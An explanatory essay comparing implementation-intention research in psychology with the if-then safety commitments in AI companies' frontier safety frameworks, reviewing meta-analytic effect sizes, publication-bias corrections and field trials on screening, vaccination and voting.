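# If-Then Plans in Psychology and If-Then Safety Commitments by AI Companies

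## What if-then plans and if-then commitments are

An if-then plan is a decision to do a particular thing when a particular situation comes up, such as "if it is raining at six, I will take the bus". Psychologists have studied these plans since the 1990s under the name "implementation intentions", often to help people exercise, take their medicine or turn up for appointments. An if-then commitment is a published promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company that if one of its models has a specified dangerous ability, the company will put specified safeguards in place and hold the model back until it has done so.

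If-then plans and if-then commitments developed in different fields for different purposes, but they share a grammatical form. People who put their intentions into that form act on them more often than people who don't, which raises the question of whether a company that words its safety promises this way is more likely to keep them.

### The gap between intending and doing

A goal intention is a decision to reach some end ("I intend to achieve Z") that leaves open when, where and how. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports figures from a review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. The median share of people who intended to act but didn't was 47%, compared with 7% for people who intended not to act but did. Nearly all of the mismatch between intention and action therefore comes from people who don't act on an intention to do something.

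Strengthening people's intention to do something has only a limited effect on whether they do it. Across 47 experiments that changed people's intentions, a medium-to-large change in intention produced a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

The reasons people give for failing are of quite different kinds. In one study, 70% of the participants who had intended to examine their breasts for lumps and had not done so said that they forgot. In another, 45% of those who had failed to exercise as intended said they were too busy. People who had meant to use a condom and didn't had often not forgotten anything; at the time, they cared more about having sex than about protection from HIV. Prestwich and colleagues call the first kind a failure of memory and the other two "goal reprioritization", in which a person postpones or drops an intention because something else has become more pressing. Some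 intentions also fail because the person lacks the money, skill or opportunity, and some because the person never worked out what to do. ("Losing weight" is not something anyone can start doing at ten past four.)

Real cases mix forgetting with competing priorities. *Beyond good intentions* (Rogers, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) opens with a man called Bob who keeps meaning to have a mole looked at. His team at work is short-staffed, his mother needs help with her house, and the seasons go by. When he finally sees the dermatologist, the mole is malignant. It is hard to say how much of the delay was forgetting and how much was Bob putting other things first, and he might not know himself.

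### What an if-then plan adds

An if-then plan takes the form "if situation Y arises, then I will do X". Keller, Bieleke and Gollwitzer (2019) add, in *Mindset Theory of Action Phases and If-Then Planning*, that the situation must be critical and the response must serve a goal the person already has. For example, someone with the goal intention "I intend to exercise more" could choose an action that would count (jogging for 20 minutes) and a suitable occasion (tomorrow morning before work), and link them in the plan "if it is tomorrow morning and I have not yet left for work, then I will go jogging for 20 minutes". The "if" part is the trigger, which psychologists call the cue, and the "then" part is the planned response. A trigger can also be an obstacle. The plan "if a distraction comes up, then I will ignore it" helped schoolchildren aged five to eight cope with attractive distractions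 better than merely intending to ignore them did.

People who make such plans do better on average than people who only hold the goal. Psychologists think this is because forming the plan helps people spot the situation faster and start the planned response with less thought.

This rests on a theory that divides pursuing a goal into two phases, choosing it and carrying it out. In the choosing phase, people ask how desirable and how feasible the goal is. If-then plans belong to the second phase, and Prestwich and colleagues describe them as subordinate to the goal intention. It follows, though they do not put it in these words, that a plan doesn't change what a person gains or loses by acting. Planning to jog doesn't make jogging more pleasant or add a penalty for staying in bed. If the jogger decides that she doesn't care about exercise, the plan gives her no new reason to get up. Rogers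 and colleagues, who want policymakers to prompt people to make plans, present it as an advantage that people keep their autonomy.

This is what separates an if-then plan from several things that resemble it.

A commitment device penalizes people for breaking their word or makes breaking it impossible. One example is a deposit that a person forfeits by failing. An if-then plan, by contrast, leaves the consequences of failing unchanged. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) mathematically models an AI race with a commitment device. Before they interact, two competitors can promise each other to act safely in every round, and the promise stands only if both agree to it. A competitor who promises and then acts unsafely may face a sanction, from the rival or from an outside institution, that slows it down in the race. One who never promised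 can act unsafely without punishment. The penalty therefore accounts for much of any benefit the promise has in this model.

People plan around what others tell them they will do, so announcing an intention creates social pressure to stick to it, according to *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022). But Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite experimental work on intentions that serve a person's identity, such as the intention to study hard in someone who wants to be a lawyer. People are less likely to carry out these intentions when others take notice of them, apparently because the recognition already makes them feel like the person they wanted to become. Publicizing progress seems to work better. In a pooled analysis of 138 programmes that got people to monitor their progress, the effects were larger when people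 physically recorded it or made it public. If something similar is true of companies, publishing test results might do more than announcing a policy, but that's a guess.

A specific goal, such as "run 20 kilometres a week", sets how much to do but not when or where. Specific goals produce better performance than instructions to "do your best", as Sheeran and Webb also note, even though such goals contain no "if".

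If-then plans are hardest to distinguish from contingency plans, which have the same conditional form. A hospital's plan for a power cut is a document that someone has to remember, find and follow. The jogger's plan works through her memory, because forming it linked the thought of the situation to the thought of the response. In this respect, a company's if-then commitment is closer to the hospital's plan than to the jogger's. In their survey of biases that could distort decisions about AI safety, Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) give if-then commitments as an example of an emergency response protocol.

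### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an early version of if-then commitments in 2023, and explained the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His general formula is that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment, development or both if it needs time to prepare them.

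His worked example concerns advice on weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to interactively coach a malicious person until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the notes, he adds that the person has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might mean anything above 10%.

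The trigger calls for two safeguards because there are two ways to get the advice. One is to use a "jailbreak", a pattern of dialogue that gets around the training developers give their models to refuse dangerous requests. When Karnofsky was writing, jailbreaks could get a model to help with nearly anything. So a company whose model has the ability may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. The other is to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since anyone who has them can undo the training to refuse. So the company may store the weights only where a terrorist is highly unlikely to get them.

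A company that cannot yet manage both safeguards should delay deploying or even storing such a model until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

Nobody can observe this trigger directly. The ideal test would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they succeed in making and releasing the weapon, but no one will run it. Developers therefore mostly use easier tests, such as questions on chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on them is probably still far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. So a company can leave a buffer by introducing the safeguards when tests suggest that the model is close to having the ability.

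Karnofsky thinks the if-then form is useful for several reasons. People who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who expect them never can agree on the same commitment, since the second group believes it will require little beyond testing. The form also gives test designers something definite to test for and lets a company budget for safeguards years ahead, and regulators can later adopt whatever has proved workable. These reasons do not include making a company more likely to keep its word. For that he looks to outside auditors and eventually to law, and he warns against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also allows for an escape clause, which would let a company set its commitment aside if a developer that does not follow such rules is close to building a more capable model.

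Companies publish their if-then commitments in safety frameworks, documents that list the dangerous abilities each company tests for and what it will do about them. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards; Painter (2025) uses the term "conditional red lines" in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". It commits not to deploy a model past the "High" threshold without sufficient safeguards, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model past the "Critical" threshold.

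In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Nine of them had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. So the full form, with a trigger, safeguards and a delay, is common but not universal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless treats if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks, and illustrates them with a similar example of a novice and a weapon.

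### The two forms side by side

| | If-then plan | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The person who will act | The company |
| What the trigger is | A situation the person can recognize on the spot | An ability that staff have to infer from tests |
| Who notices the trigger | The same person | Evaluation staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who acts | The same person | Other staff, who secure the weights, restrict the product or postpone the launch |
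| How soon | At once | After long preparation, which has to start before the trigger |
| Who is watching | Often nobody | The board, employees, the press, any auditors, and in some places the state |
| Who can rewrite it | The person, at any time and in silence | The company, usually by publishing a new version |

The jogger responds after her trigger, but a company's safeguards have to exist by the time its trigger arrives, a difference that the row on timing does not show. Good security for model weights takes a lot of work. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to increase hiring sharply to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level. The only response a company can produce on the day is to wait. Delay, which is also the part of an if-then commitment that costs the company most, is therefore the only part that closely resembles the "then" of a psychologist's plan.

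The last two rows are changing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes the text of a California law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. To that extent, the law turns a promise into something like a commitment device. But each developer still defines its own thresholds, and all twelve companies in METR's count provide for updating their frameworks. Anthropic's framework had reached version 2.2 by the time of that count and has changed again since, as a later section explains.

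### The argument from analogy

If the success of if-then plans is to tell us anything about companies, the reasoning has to go roughly like this:

1. If-then plans improve follow-through in individuals.
2. They do so through processes that psychologists can identify.
3. A company's if-then commitment engages those processes, or puts substitutes in place that do the same work.
4. Companies fail to keep safety promises for reasons that those processes address.

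Therefore companies will keep if-then commitments better than they keep general pledges.

Searches found no published version of this argument. The closest work is a survey by Davies and Roy-Stang. In one part, they recommend securing if-then commitments from the leading AI companies well before any crisis, arguing that people weigh large consequences more rationally when a decision is not imminent. In another, they recommend implementation intentions to individual AI users, such as resolving to fact-check any text an AI system generates for them. They don't connect the two recommendations. The argument is therefore a reconstruction, and nobody has had occasion to defend it.

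Psychologists have direct evidence for the claims about individuals, although Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025) note in *Psychology of Planning* that the benefit depends on several things, including features of the people, their goals and their plans. The claims are harder to extend to companies, because a company has no memory of its own in which a situation and a response could become linked. Its staff and procedures might serve the same purpose. A fixed schedule of tests might replace the jogger's alertness to her cue, and a rule that leaves managers little room for judgement might replace her automatic response. We need evidence on groups and organizations to learn whether such substitutes work as well, or at all.

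The fourth premise looks the weakest. If-then plans are very good at preventing forgetting, but a company with an evaluation team and a published framework is unlikely to forget that it has a threshold. It is much easier to imagine test results arriving shortly before a launch that matters more to the company than it did when the framework was written. That would be reprioritization, which is Bob's problem on a larger scale. Prestwich and colleagues think plans help with this too, because the cue can set off the response even when the goal has slipped to the back of the person's mind. But Karnofsky's warning about commercial opportunities describes a different case, in which somebody has reconsidered the goal and decided to give it up.

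The conclusion is modest, since it only compares if-then commitments with general pledges, and a company could keep its if-then commitments better than its general pledges and still keep them badly. It would also be hard to confirm, because an if-then commitment not only has a trigger but is also far more specific than a pledge to "develop AI responsibly", and specific goals work better than vague ones with or without an "if". So even if companies kept their if-then commitments better, the reason might be that the commitments were specific rather than that they had a trigger.

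## How much if-then plans improve follow-through

People who make an if-then plan follow through more often, on average, than people who only hold the goal, but how much more often is less clear. The best-known estimate, from 2006, is a medium-to-large effect. The largest review since then found an average effect a little over half that size, and one correction for unpublished studies reduces it to less than a quarter of the 2006 estimate. In large field experiments, prompting people to plan has raised follow-through by between zero and about four percentage points.

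### Effect sizes and missing studies

One study of if-then plans might count minutes of exercise, another portions of fruit, and another the milliseconds it takes to press a key. To compare them, researchers convert each result into an effect size d, which is the difference between the averages of the two groups divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

d = (average with a plan − average without a plan) / standard deviation within the groups

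Suppose people who intend to exercise average 100 minutes a week, people who have also made a plan average 125, and the standard deviation within each group is 50 minutes. Then the effect size, d, is 25/50, or 0.5. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, though a small effect on cancer screening, for example, can matter a great deal.

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies into a weighted average, but it can only include studies that researchers can find. As Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2023) explain in *Robust Bayesian Meta-Analysis*, studies with statistically significant results are more likely to be published. This publication bias makes an average of published studies too high.

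Publication bias inflates the results of small studies most. In a study with 20 people in each group, the difference between groups has to be at least about d = 0.64 to be statistically significant. So if the true effect is d = 0.3, a study of that size can get a significant positive result only if, by chance, it measures an effect more than twice as large as the true one.

When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies for the Reproducibility Project, the original effects were about twice as large on average as the repeated ones. Kvarven (2019) thinks publication bias and selective reporting are likely at least part of the reason. Research on if-then plans probably has the same problem.

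### From 94 tests to 642

The meta-analysis people usually cite is *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), by Paschal Sheeran and Peter Gollwitzer, the psychologist who introduced implementation intentions. It combined 94 independent tests, with more than 8,000 participants in all, and found that if-then plans had an average effect of d = 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 0.7) on whether people reached their goals. The goals involved health, achievement and personal relationships, and the plans helped people get started and protect efforts already under way.

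*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reports that most of the 94 tests compared planners with people who had formed a goal intention, which itself makes success more likely. So the 0.65 mostly measures what a plan adds for someone who already has a goal.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran made only a simple check for publication bias in 2006, comparing published with unpublished studies. The averages were nearly the same (0.65 and 0.67), according to Yu-kai Chou's *An S-Tier Behavioral Designer's Guide to If-Then Planning*, a consultant's summary of the research. This is reassuring only if the unpublished studies they found resemble those they missed.

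Fourteen years later, *Changing behavior using the model of action phases* (Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2020) combined the average effects from earlier meta-analyses and got a slightly lower figure of 0.54. The individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.24 to 0.99. The combined average carries over any bias in the original meta-analyses.

The largest review, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025, first published online in 2024), combined 642 independent tests and found that if-then plans helped with thinking, feeling and acting. Average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome, with an overall average of 0.36.

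The lowest figure, 0.27, is for behaviour. *How If-Then Plans Bridge the Intention-Action Gap*, a glossary entry from The Behavioral Scientist, gives this figure, and Chou's summary reports the same one, based on 301 tests. It is the most relevant figure for follow-through because the others cover things like attention and emotion. It is therefore a much better guide than the 0.66 to whether a plan will get someone to the dentist.

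It isn't clear why the average fell so far between 2006 and 2025. The newer review covers a wider range of outcomes, which may account for some of the drop. Studies may also have improved, or have come to report smaller effects for other reasons. In *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026) noticed that more recent studies of children tend to report smaller effects, and they suggest this may be due to changes in study design, in the children sampled or in publication practices.

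Gollwitzer or Sheeran, and usually both, helped write every general review above and the 2025 survey article *Psychology of Planning*. They have spent decades on the theory and presumably want it to be right, but they also produced the analysis that lowers the estimated effect the most. Recent reviews of narrower topics by other researchers report averages of 0.31 and 0.20, well below the 2006 figure but not far from Gollwitzer and Sheeran's latest one.

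### Why the corrections disagree

Sheeran and colleagues found strong evidence of publication bias in the 642 tests. They corrected for it in two ways and got very different results. Trim-and-fill lowered the average effect only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.35, while robust Bayesian meta-analysis lowered it to 0.15. Breitwieser and Reinelt also report the drop from 0.36 to 0.15, and The Behavioral Scientist gives the 95% interval for the lower estimate as 0.08 to 0.22.

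Trim-and-fill starts from a plot of each study's effect against its precision. If no studies are missing, the plot should look like a symmetrical funnel, with the large studies close together near the true effect and the small ones scattered evenly on both sides. If small studies with disappointing results have gone unpublished, one side of the funnel has a gap. Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies would fill the gap, adds them as mirror images of studies on the other side, and recalculates the average. The method assumes that the missing studies are those with the lowest results. If journals instead reject studies because they fall short of statistical significance, trim-and-fill can leave much of the bias in place.

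Robust Bayesian meta-analysis fits several models, which differ in whether they include a real effect and in what kind of publication bias, if any, they include. The final estimate is an average over all the models, with more weight given to those that fit the data better.

Critics think this method corrects too much. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method pulls an estimate towards zero twice, once through its starting assumption about how large effects usually are, and again through the models with no effect, which add a zero to the average.

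This objection is probably weaker for if-then plans than for other topics. Chou reports that the Bayesian analysis found extreme evidence that the effect is real. If so, the models with no effect must have carried almost no weight in the average. With 642 tests, the starting assumption shouldn't matter much either. The 0.15 seems more likely to come from how the models treat small studies with large effects.

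Breitwieser and Reinelt's review of children makes that kind of disagreement easier to see, because they ran several corrections on a much smaller set of results. They had 52 effect sizes from 42 studies, with 12,957 children in total, and found an average of g = 0.31 (g is a version of d with a small adjustment for sample size). Then they tried to remove the bias:

| What they did | Average effect |
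|---|---|
| No correction | 0.31 |
| Extrapolated from small studies to a perfectly precise one | 0.15 |
| Estimated how far journals favour significant results | 0.38 |
| Inferred the effect from the pattern of significant results (three methods) | 0.35 to 0.39 |
| Left out six outliers | 0.18 |

The extrapolation gives a low estimate because smaller studies found larger effects, and the method treats that whole pattern as bias. The estimate based on which results journals favour is high because 36 of the 52 results in the review were not significant, so there was little sign of anyone hiding failures.

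Both could be wrong. The larger effects in small studies might be real, because these are often laboratory experiments, in which an experimenter can make sure that every child has learned the plan and then measure the result a few minutes later. But some of the large effects look like flukes. One study had an effect size of 2.85, far more than one would expect from a one-sentence plan, and once Breitwieser and Reinelt left out the six outliers, the remaining studies agreed quite well. However, the average rose to around 0.5 when they left out the studies with the highest risk of bias.

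Judging by the 642-test review, the average effect is probably between 0.15 and 0.35. The effect on behaviour is more likely to be in the lower part of that range, since it was only 0.27 before any correction. An effect of zero looks unlikely, because all the corrections for if-then plans have left some effect. By contrast, when Szászi and colleagues corrected the average effect of "nudges" (small changes in how choices are presented), they got −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

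### What the numbers mean in people

An effect size is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a number of people. The usual conversion imagines that everyone has some underlying tendency to act, and that those above a certain point act and the rest don't. A plan shifts everyone's tendency upwards by d standard deviations. If the tendencies follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one), then one standard deviation is worth about 1.81 on the scale of log-odds, and the plan multiplies the odds of acting by

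odds ratio = e^(1.81 × d)

Suppose half of the people who only have a goal follow through, close to the 53% implied by the studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening in the previous section. Their odds of following through are 1 to 1. At d = 0.65, an if-then plan multiplies these odds by e^(1.81 × 0.65), or about 3.2. With odds of 3.2 to 1, about 76% (3.2/4.2) of people with a plan would follow through.

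| Estimate | d | Odds ratio | Follow through with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 average | 0.65 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 642 tests, behaviour only | 0.27 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes, Bayesian correction | 0.15 | 1.3 | 57% |

If 50 out of 100 people would act without an if-then plan, between 7 and 26 more would act with one. Based on the figure for behaviour, 12 more would act and 38 still wouldn't.

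The gain is smaller when most people would have acted anyway or hardly anyone would. At d = 0.27, a plan raises the share of people who act from 10% to about 15%, or from 90% to about 94%. The conversion to percentages is also rough, because three of the four rows mix behaviour with outcomes like reaction times, which don't translate naturally into how many people acted.

### Diet, exercise and the environment

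For most practical purposes, a review of the behaviour in question is a better guide than an average across many behaviours. Healthy eating has had several such reviews. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) lists earlier average effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26 for healthy eating. Correcting for publication bias reduced the 0.26 to 0.12, and the researchers who reported the 0.51 warned that weak control groups might have inflated it.

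Melum and Martiny-Huenger's own review is about fruit and vegetables. They only included studies whose control group received the same encouragement to eat more fruit and vegetables, so that the plan was the only difference. Ten articles qualified, with 12 comparisons and 2,399 adults, and the follow-ups came between one week and two years later. The planners ate 0.29 of a portion more per day than the control groups, or roughly an extra apple every three or four days, which is an effect size of 0.20.

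All 12 comparisons relied on people's own reports of what they ate, which could matter quite a lot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* summarizes work by Presseau and colleagues that compares objective measurements with self-reports. Planning had effects of between 0.14 and 0.37 on health behaviour that researchers measured objectively, and between 0.19 and 0.77 on health behaviour that people reported themselves. The ranges overlap, but people who have just written down a plan to eat more apples may remember eating more than they did.

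Results are less consistent for exercise and sustainable living. Belanger-Gravel, Godin and Amireault (2013) noted mixed results for exercise at the start of *A meta-analytic review of the effect of implementation intentions on physical activity*, and Chou puts the average effects from reviews of exercise at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Carrero Bosch, Valor Martínez and colleagues (2025) cited mixed results among consumers who want to live more sustainably as their reason for carrying out *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of implementation intentions for pro-environmental behavior adoption*, in which they look for the conditions under which planning works better.

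### Field experiments

Field experiments avoid some of these problems. The better ones take their outcomes from official records rather than participants' self-reports, and they can be large enough that publication bias matters less.

In 2000, Sheeran and Orbell published an early study of 114 women who were due for cervical screening at a medical practice in rural England. They asked some of the women to write down when, where and how they would make an appointment. Medical records showed that 92% of these women attended screening within three months, compared with 69% of the others. The Behavioral Scientist notes that both groups were already highly motivated, and that only half of the women who received the study's questionnaire had returned it.

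Neter and colleagues (2014) ran a trial more than 200 times as large on another kind of cancer screening. They studied over 27,000 Israelis who received a home test for bowel cancer in the post. Some kits came with a leaflet that used the if-then form to set out when, where and how to do the test, and the others came with a standard leaflet. According to Coglode's *If in this scenario, we then plan to do that*, 71.4% of the people with the if-then leaflet took the test, compared with 67.9% of the rest. That is a difference of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 23 in the English study. The difference is probably smaller partly because the women in England wrote their own plans, while the Israelis only received a leaflet, which many of them may not have read. But we would also expect a larger trial to find a smaller effect if small studies tend to become well known when their effects are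 large.

In 2011, Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a similar experiment with flu vaccinations. They added a prompt to some copies of a mailing about vaccination that an employer was sending its staff. One version asked employees to write down the date they would go, and another asked for a date and a time. The vaccination rate was 33.1% among employees whose mailing had no prompt. It was 1.5 percentage points higher with the date prompt, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 4.2 points higher with the date-and-time prompt, which was. Asking for a time as well may have helped, but the fact that only one of the two increases was significant doesn't establish that the prompts differ in effect.

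In the largest of these experiments, Nickerson and Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic presidential primary. Callers asked some of them whether they intended to vote, and then what time they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. According to official records, turnout was 43.8% among people on the list for these calls and 42.9% among people who weren't due to get a call.

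People often quote this study as showing an increase of 4.1 percentage points. The Behavioral Scientist explains that 4.1 is an estimate for the people the callers reached, and that the difference for the whole group was 0.9. (These figures imply that the callers reached a little over a fifth of their list.) The estimate rises to 9.1 points for people who were the only eligible voter in their household, and there was no significant effect in households with several. The reason isn't clear, but people who live with other voters may already have a plan because someone has asked when they are going.

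Another weakness of the voting experiment is that the calls did more than prompt a plan. Asking people whether they intend to do something makes them slightly more likely to do it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* found an average effect of 0.24 across 116 tests, or 0.15 after trim-and-fill. The comparison group wasn't due to get a call, so the question about voting and the reminder that there was an election could each account for some of the difference.

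*The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (Carrera et al., 2018) found that planning gym visits did not increase attendance, as measured by the gym's check-in records. The experiment recruited 877 people at a private gym. The planners chose the days and times they would come over the next two weeks, while the control group recorded the days they had exercised in the previous two. Carrera and colleagues contrast the lack of effect with the positive results for vaccinations, screening and voting, which are one-time actions, whereas going to the gym has to be repeated.

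That may be the explanation, but the effect sizes suggest that the gym experiment may simply have been too small. Reversing the conversion above gives a d of about 0.10 for the flu result and about 0.09 for the bowel cancer result. The voting result is 0.02 for the whole list, and about 0.09 for the people the callers reached, if their turnout would otherwise have been anywhere near the average. If prompts like these typically have an effect of about 0.1, an experiment with 877 people, split evenly between the groups, would fail to detect it about two times in three. The gym experiment is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as 0.27 for this kind of prompt and this kind of behaviour, but it is not good evidence that planning works for one-off actions and fails for repeated ones.

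An effect of 0.1 is also lower than every average in the conversion table, including the Bayesian-corrected one. Part of the reason must be that these were very light prompts, which many people will have ignored. In a laboratory study, the experimenter can make sure that everyone makes the plan. A prompt that costs almost nothing and gets 4 more people in 100 vaccinated is well worth having, but the effect is much smaller than the 26 in 100 of the 2006 average.

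### Whether the if-then wording matters

All of this evidence is about whether making a plan beats not making one, not whether putting the plan in if-then form helps. Someone who writes "jogging, Thursday, 7 a.m., from my front door" has chosen an action and an occasion just as specifically as someone who writes "if it is 7 a.m. on Thursday, then I will go jogging from my front door". Comparing if-then plans with other specific plans is more useful for anyone drafting a safety commitment, because the alternative to an if-then commitment could be a schedule rather than a vague pledge.

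The main evidence that if-then wording helps comes from Sheeran and colleagues, who found larger effects when plans had an if-then format. Melum and Martiny-Huenger report an average effect of 0.43 for if-then plans across 373 comparisons, and Chou reports 0.29 for plans that were simple schedules. If half of people follow through with only a goal, about 68% would with an if-then plan and about 63% with a simple schedule.

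However, these averages come from different studies, which differ in more than how the plans were worded. Melum and Martiny-Huenger explain that Sheeran and colleagues could only classify a plan as if-then when they could find out what it said. That is easy for a laboratory experiment in which everyone receives the same plan, but much harder for a field study in which people write their own plans and the article doesn't list them. Laboratory experiments are therefore heavily overrepresented in the group with the 0.43 average. If they find larger effects for other reasons, comparing the averages will overstate the benefit of the if-then format.

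Melum and Martiny-Huenger offer a plausible account of why the format might help. They say that a proper if-then plan has a cue the person can perceive, a response they can carry out directly, and a clear link between the two. On this view, "going for a run on Thursday at 6 p.m." falls short because nothing happens at 6 p.m. to catch the runner's attention, and because a run takes preparation that the runner may forget. The plans in the gym experiment were also tied to calendar times. The flu prompt likewise asked only for a date and a time, yet it seems to have worked, which weakens the possible defense that Carrera and colleagues never tested a proper if-then plan.

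Melum and Martiny-Huenger's results don't suggest that the strict if-then format is especially powerful. They excluded every study whose plans didn't meet their definition, yet their average effect of 0.20 was lower than the 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26 from earlier reviews of healthy eating that included looser plans. They say there is little basis for guessing why, because the reviews also differ in the foods they covered and the control groups they accepted. Still, if the if-then form accounted for most of the effect, one would expect the strict review to find a higher average.

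Some research on children points in the same direction. In one of their analyses, Breitwieser and Reinelt found that worksheets with a ready-made structure for the plan worked better than the standard if-then sentence. But only four studies used such worksheets, and the difference appeared only after the researchers removed two studies with an unusually strong influence on the results, so this evidence is weak.

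An experiment would settle the matter if everyone had the same goal and chose the same occasion and action, but only some of them put these into an if-then sentence. Chou claims that people who plan to fill in a questionnaire at 3 p.m. are more likely to do it if they use an if-then sentence, with 3 p.m. as the cue for getting the questionnaire out of their bag, than if they simply say they will do it at that time. But he gives no figures and doesn't name a study, and his example isn't quite a fair test because only the if-then version mentions the bag.

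Who writes the plan seems to matter less. In a 2009 trial by Armitage, which Chou also describes, people cut down on alcohol whether they wrote their own if-then plans or received them from the researchers, with no significant difference between the groups. Most of the children in Breitwieser and Reinelt's review followed plans an adult had given them. This is mildly encouraging for organizations, where people often carry out plans that others wrote, although the drinkers and the children were acting for themselves rather than for an organization.

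The research therefore supports making safety commitments specific far more than it supports wording them with "if". A company could promise that "if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then we will hold it back until safeguards are in place". Or it could promise to test every model for this ability four weeks before release and to have the safeguards ready by then. The research on individuals gives little reason to expect that the company would keep the first promise better than the second. A company may still need the conditional because it can't know in advance which of its models will be dangerous, but that has nothing to do with how people remember their plans.

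## Noticing the trigger

If-then plans seem to work partly by making their triggers easier to notice. Laboratory experiments support this fairly well, but this effect can only help with triggers that people can perceive. People can't directly perceive a dangerous ability in an AI model. A company's staff have to infer it from tests, and the largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology was inconclusive.

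### Why planned cues are easier to notice

When people form an if-then plan, they choose a future situation as their cue to act. Psychologists think the idea of that situation then stays more active in memory, so it comes to mind more readily. They call this cue accessibility. They can't observe it directly, so they measure how fast people react to words connected with the cue.

*Action Control by Implementation Intentions* (Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) describes an early test by Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Midden. Everyone had the goal of redeeming a coupon, and half also made an if-then plan for doing it. All the participants then took a lexical decision test, in which people decide as fast as they can whether each string of letters is a word. The planners were quicker to recognize words related to the situation in their plan.

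Parks-Stamm and colleagues had 56 students listen to a story that went by too fast for anyone to catch everything. The students had to type the first letter of every five-letter word they heard. The experimenter told all of them that the most common five-letter words would be "Laura" and "mouse", and showed them both words on a card. But only half the students made plans like "If I hear the word 'Laura', then I will immediately press the L".

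| Average number of words caught | With plans | Goal only |
|---|---|---|
| "Laura" and "mouse" (23 in the story) | 21.4 | 19.7 |
| Other five-letter words (22 in the story) | 10.6 | 12.4 |

The planners also responded to "Laura" and "mouse" about a quarter faster. However, they missed more of the other words, and their total was no better than anyone else's. The plans had shifted their attention without increasing it. In a second experiment, the words were easy to spot because they all began with D, and the planners missed no more of the unplanned words than the other students did. So plans seem to make people miss other cues when the cues are hard to pick out.

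A planned cue can catch people's attention even when they would rather ignore it. Gollwitzer and Oettingen's *Planning Promotes Goal Striving* describes a study in which people had to concentrate on one stream of speech while another played. Words about the cue disrupted their concentration much more if they had made an if-then plan than if they only had the goal. Wieber and Sassenberg (2006) found something similar with written words. For a sorting task, some participants made if-then plans for which key to press when they saw "flower" or "insect", while others only had the goal. Then, in what looked like an unrelated task, everyone had to say whether other strings of letters were words while "flower" or "insect" sometimes appeared as a distraction. The distraction slowed down only the people with if-then plans.

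In two experiments, Webb and Sheeran (2004), in *Identifying good opportunities to act*, found that people with if-then plans responded to their cue faster and more accurately than other people, and were no more likely to respond to similar but wrong cues. Watching for a cue can still slow down whatever else a person is doing. Cohen, Jaudas and Gollwitzer (2008), in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember*, found that this slowdown depends on how many cues the person is watching for.

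None of this shows that noticing the cue is why planners reach their goals more often. To find out, psychologists use mediation analysis, which tests statistically whether a plan affects success by way of an intermediate step. In *How do implementation intentions promote goal attainment?*, Webb and Sheeran (2007) asked people to respond quickly to a made-up word, "avenda". Some made an if-then plan to do so, while others only familiarized themselves with the word. The researchers then measured how readily "avenda" came to mind and how strongly people connected it with the response. The planners did better, and each measure accounted for part of their advantage.

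Webb and Sheeran found the same pattern a year later in *Mechanisms of implementation intention effects* (2008). The paper also combined 66 tests of whether making a plan strengthens people's intentions or their confidence that they can succeed. Planning had almost no effect on either, which makes it less likely that plans work simply by getting people to want the goal more.

Mediation analysis is weaker evidence than an experiment, though. Webb and Sheeran assigned people to make plans, but they couldn't assign them a level of cue accessibility. Some planners may have paid more attention to the instructions, which could have made the word come to mind more easily and separately improved their performance. The cue in these laboratory tasks also usually arrives within minutes, whereas an AI company may write down a threshold years before it has a model that reaches it.

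### What makes a good trigger

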